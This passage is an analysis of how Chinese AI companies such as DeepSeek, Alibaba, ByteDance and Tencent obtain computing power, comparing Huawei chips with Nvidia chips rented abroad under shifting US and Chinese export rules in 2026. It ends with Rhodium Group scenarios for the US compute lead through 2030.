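DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would therefore roughly match the current computing power of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers. ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia would too, with less than a quarter as many chips as DeepSeek's. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and took nearly three years to reach that capacity. Horinger should reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, around the time DeepSeek's campus opens, so DeepSeek's cluster would probably not be among the very largest by then.

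### Companies that use both

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have reportedly rented Nvidia chips abroad while using Chinese chips at home. A company that can get both Nvidia and Huawei chips usually gets more for its money by training models on Nvidia's and running the finished models on Huawei's, though companies don't divide the work strictly this way.

DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it has apparently done most of its training on its own Nvidia chips and not on rented ones.

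Alibaba also designs its own chips. In September 2026 its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Alibaba has an interest in promoting its own chip, and Huawei would presumably dispute the claim. With an in-house chip, Alibaba would not have to wait for Huawei's, but it would still face the shortage of advanced memory, which both companies need.

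Alibaba can afford to try several approaches. Between July and September it invested 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), more than the highest estimate of the cost of all DeepSeek's Huawei chips. Chan reports that Alibaba warned the November rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad. Because Alibaba rents chips, designs them and runs its own cloud, it can move work around more easily than a startup, but it has more to lose from the rule.

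### What does Beijing allow?

The Chinese government applies its strictest rules to data centers it helps fund. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that Beijing had told new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. If DeepSeek's campus received state money, this policy would leave it little choice but to use Chinese chips. The report did not suggest that the ban covered rentals abroad.

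Private companies have more freedom, but Beijing has pressed them to use Chinese chips too. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell them the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, Tan describes Beijing's response as "lukewarm". Washington had approved sales of 272,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese customers by May 2026, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba*, which cites Bloomberg. Buyers still needed Beijing's permission.

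Beijing relented somewhat in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. That explanation is plausible because an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so even 160,000 of them would have twice the peak speed of DeepSeek's planned cluster.

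The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. This arrangement falls between the two routes, since the company owns its Nvidia chips but keeps most of them abroad. It would also suit Beijing if it wants Chinese companies to train good models without filling China's data centers with American hardware.

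On November 18, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had given up these sales even though Washington allowed them. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". On November 17, Jones had also ruled out reinstating Jensen Huang, who has long argued for selling to China (Tao and Chi, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, 2026). But the board brought Huang back as chief executive on November 23, so Nvidia could still reverse its decision on sales too.

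### What could interrupt each route?

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad depends on the US government, the operator's government, the operator and Nvidia. The November rule requires operators to get a license for large rentals to Chinese companies, including existing rentals. Before the rule appeared, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Datasection, an operator that gets nearly all its AI data center revenue from one customer, would struggle to meet Nvidia's requirement if that customer is Tencent.

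Beijing could also restrict rentals abroad, for example by tightening the rules on sending data out of the country. So far it has tolerated these rentals, probably because Chinese companies need the computing power.

The United States can't cut off access to Huawei chips already installed in Inner Mongolia, but it can limit how many Huawei makes. US controls already restrict the supply of advanced memory and chipmaking machines. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to make advanced chips for designers that the United States has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster. That could hurt Chinese companies that design chips but don't manufacture them. DeepSeek's main risk is therefore a late or incomplete delivery, whereas a company renting chips abroad could lose a working cluster in the middle of a project.

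### Would ending rentals slow Chinese AI or push it to Huawei?

Jensen Huang has argued that selling chips to China preserves American leadership and keeps Chinese customers reliant on US technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The argument also applies to rentals. An engineer who rents a B200 in Malaysia writes code for Nvidia's software, and that code would need changes to run on Huawei's chips. If Washington ends the rentals, Chinese developers have to make those changes, and Huawei gains customers who find and help fix faults in its products.

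Epoch AI sees a real possibility that DeepSeek and others will improve Huawei's software by pushing it to its limits. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading developers kept doing this. But Epoch thinks the process has barely begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

Huang's opponents doubt that dependence is worth much if it helps Chinese companies catch up. As Tan explains in a May 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, they argue that access to American computing power lets Chinese developers match American models sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, and then compete for the same customers. They say it also weakens Washington's bargaining position, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions for H200s while its companies can rent better chips.

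Some lawmakers also say that powerful Nvidia chips can speed up China's work on weapons design and intelligence analysis. ChinaTechNews reports that a Chinese university with military ties bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule, saying "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

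Tan also cautions that checking customers costs operators money, and that some in Southeast Asia might decide Chinese chips are less trouble. That risk seems distant, because Chinese suppliers have very few chips to export.

#### Could Huawei replace the rented chips?

Huang's argument depends on Huawei having chips to sell. ChinaTalk's central estimate was that Chinese companies rented about one million H100-equivalents abroad in the first half of 2026. Replacing them would take about two million of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 320,000 in 2026, and DeepSeek alone wants half that many.

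Huawei's entire AI chip output for 2026 comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at roughly 25 times. Much of Huawei's output has slow memory, and Chinese customers would want Huawei's chips even if rentals continued. The amount of computing power rented abroad was also growing fast. A forecast in the South China Morning Post, reported by ServerNews, had it reaching 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The growth in 2027 alone would be about twice Huawei's output for 2026.

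Some supporters of export controls overstate how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidia's output will keep growing, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between these estimates. Still, a thirteenfold increase is far beyond what Huawei can manage in a year or two, so it will not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027.

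#### What has happened since the rule?

There are already signs of both effects. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, four people told Reuters in a story carried by ChinaTechNews. Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its budget. The News International's *China's tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026) puts Tencent's original budget at 30 billion yuan or more, so half would be at least 15 billion yuan.

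That money would buy much less computing power if spent on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. At the reported asking price, 15 billion yuan buys 60,000 950DTs, or about 30,000 H100-equivalents. The same sum would buy about 55,000 B300s at $40,000 each, or nearly 140,000 H100-equivalents. Even at Epoch's lower price for the Huawei chip, Nvidia's chips would provide about two and a half times as much. Tencent would also compete with DeepSeek for scarce Huawei chips, so ending rentals could delay DeepSeek's cluster in Inner Mongolia.

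Startups seem to be suffering more. According to the same Reuters reporting, Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that losing access to chips abroad could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a possible lag of up to nine months behind competitors.

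These reports support the view that the rule slows Chinese AI, but they came very early. Reuters described Z.AI's delay about a week after the rule took effect, when operators with large existing rentals still had until February to get a license. Operators may have pulled out before the deadline, or Z.AI may also have been late for other reasons. Moonshot's warning is a prediction by a company with an interest in the outcome.

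#### The next two years or the next ten?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how policy would affect the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. In its lenient scenario, Chinese companies may rent, but only through large American cloud companies. Each scenario has two versions, one with slow growth in Chinese chip production and one with fast growth.

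| | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | Lead in 2030, fast Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Rentals through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

At any given rate of Chinese chip growth, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But Huang argues that controls make Chinese production grow faster. If he is entirely right, and strict controls lead to fast growth while lenient ones lead to slow growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would give the United States a larger lead until then, but would leave China with a stronger chip industry afterward.

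How much those early years matter depends partly on how AI develops. Rhodium traces the dispute to the possibility that AI systems will soon build their own successors with little human help. Supporters of strict controls, including the American developer Anthropic, think the United States has a limited time to use its lead before that happens. Huang expects AI to develop more gradually, so that whose chips the world uses in ten years matters more.

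Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment in American innovation. The supply figures also support delay more than any other effect. Huawei can't fill the gap in 2027, but companies that have rewritten their software for its chips by 2030 may have little reason to switch back to Nvidia.
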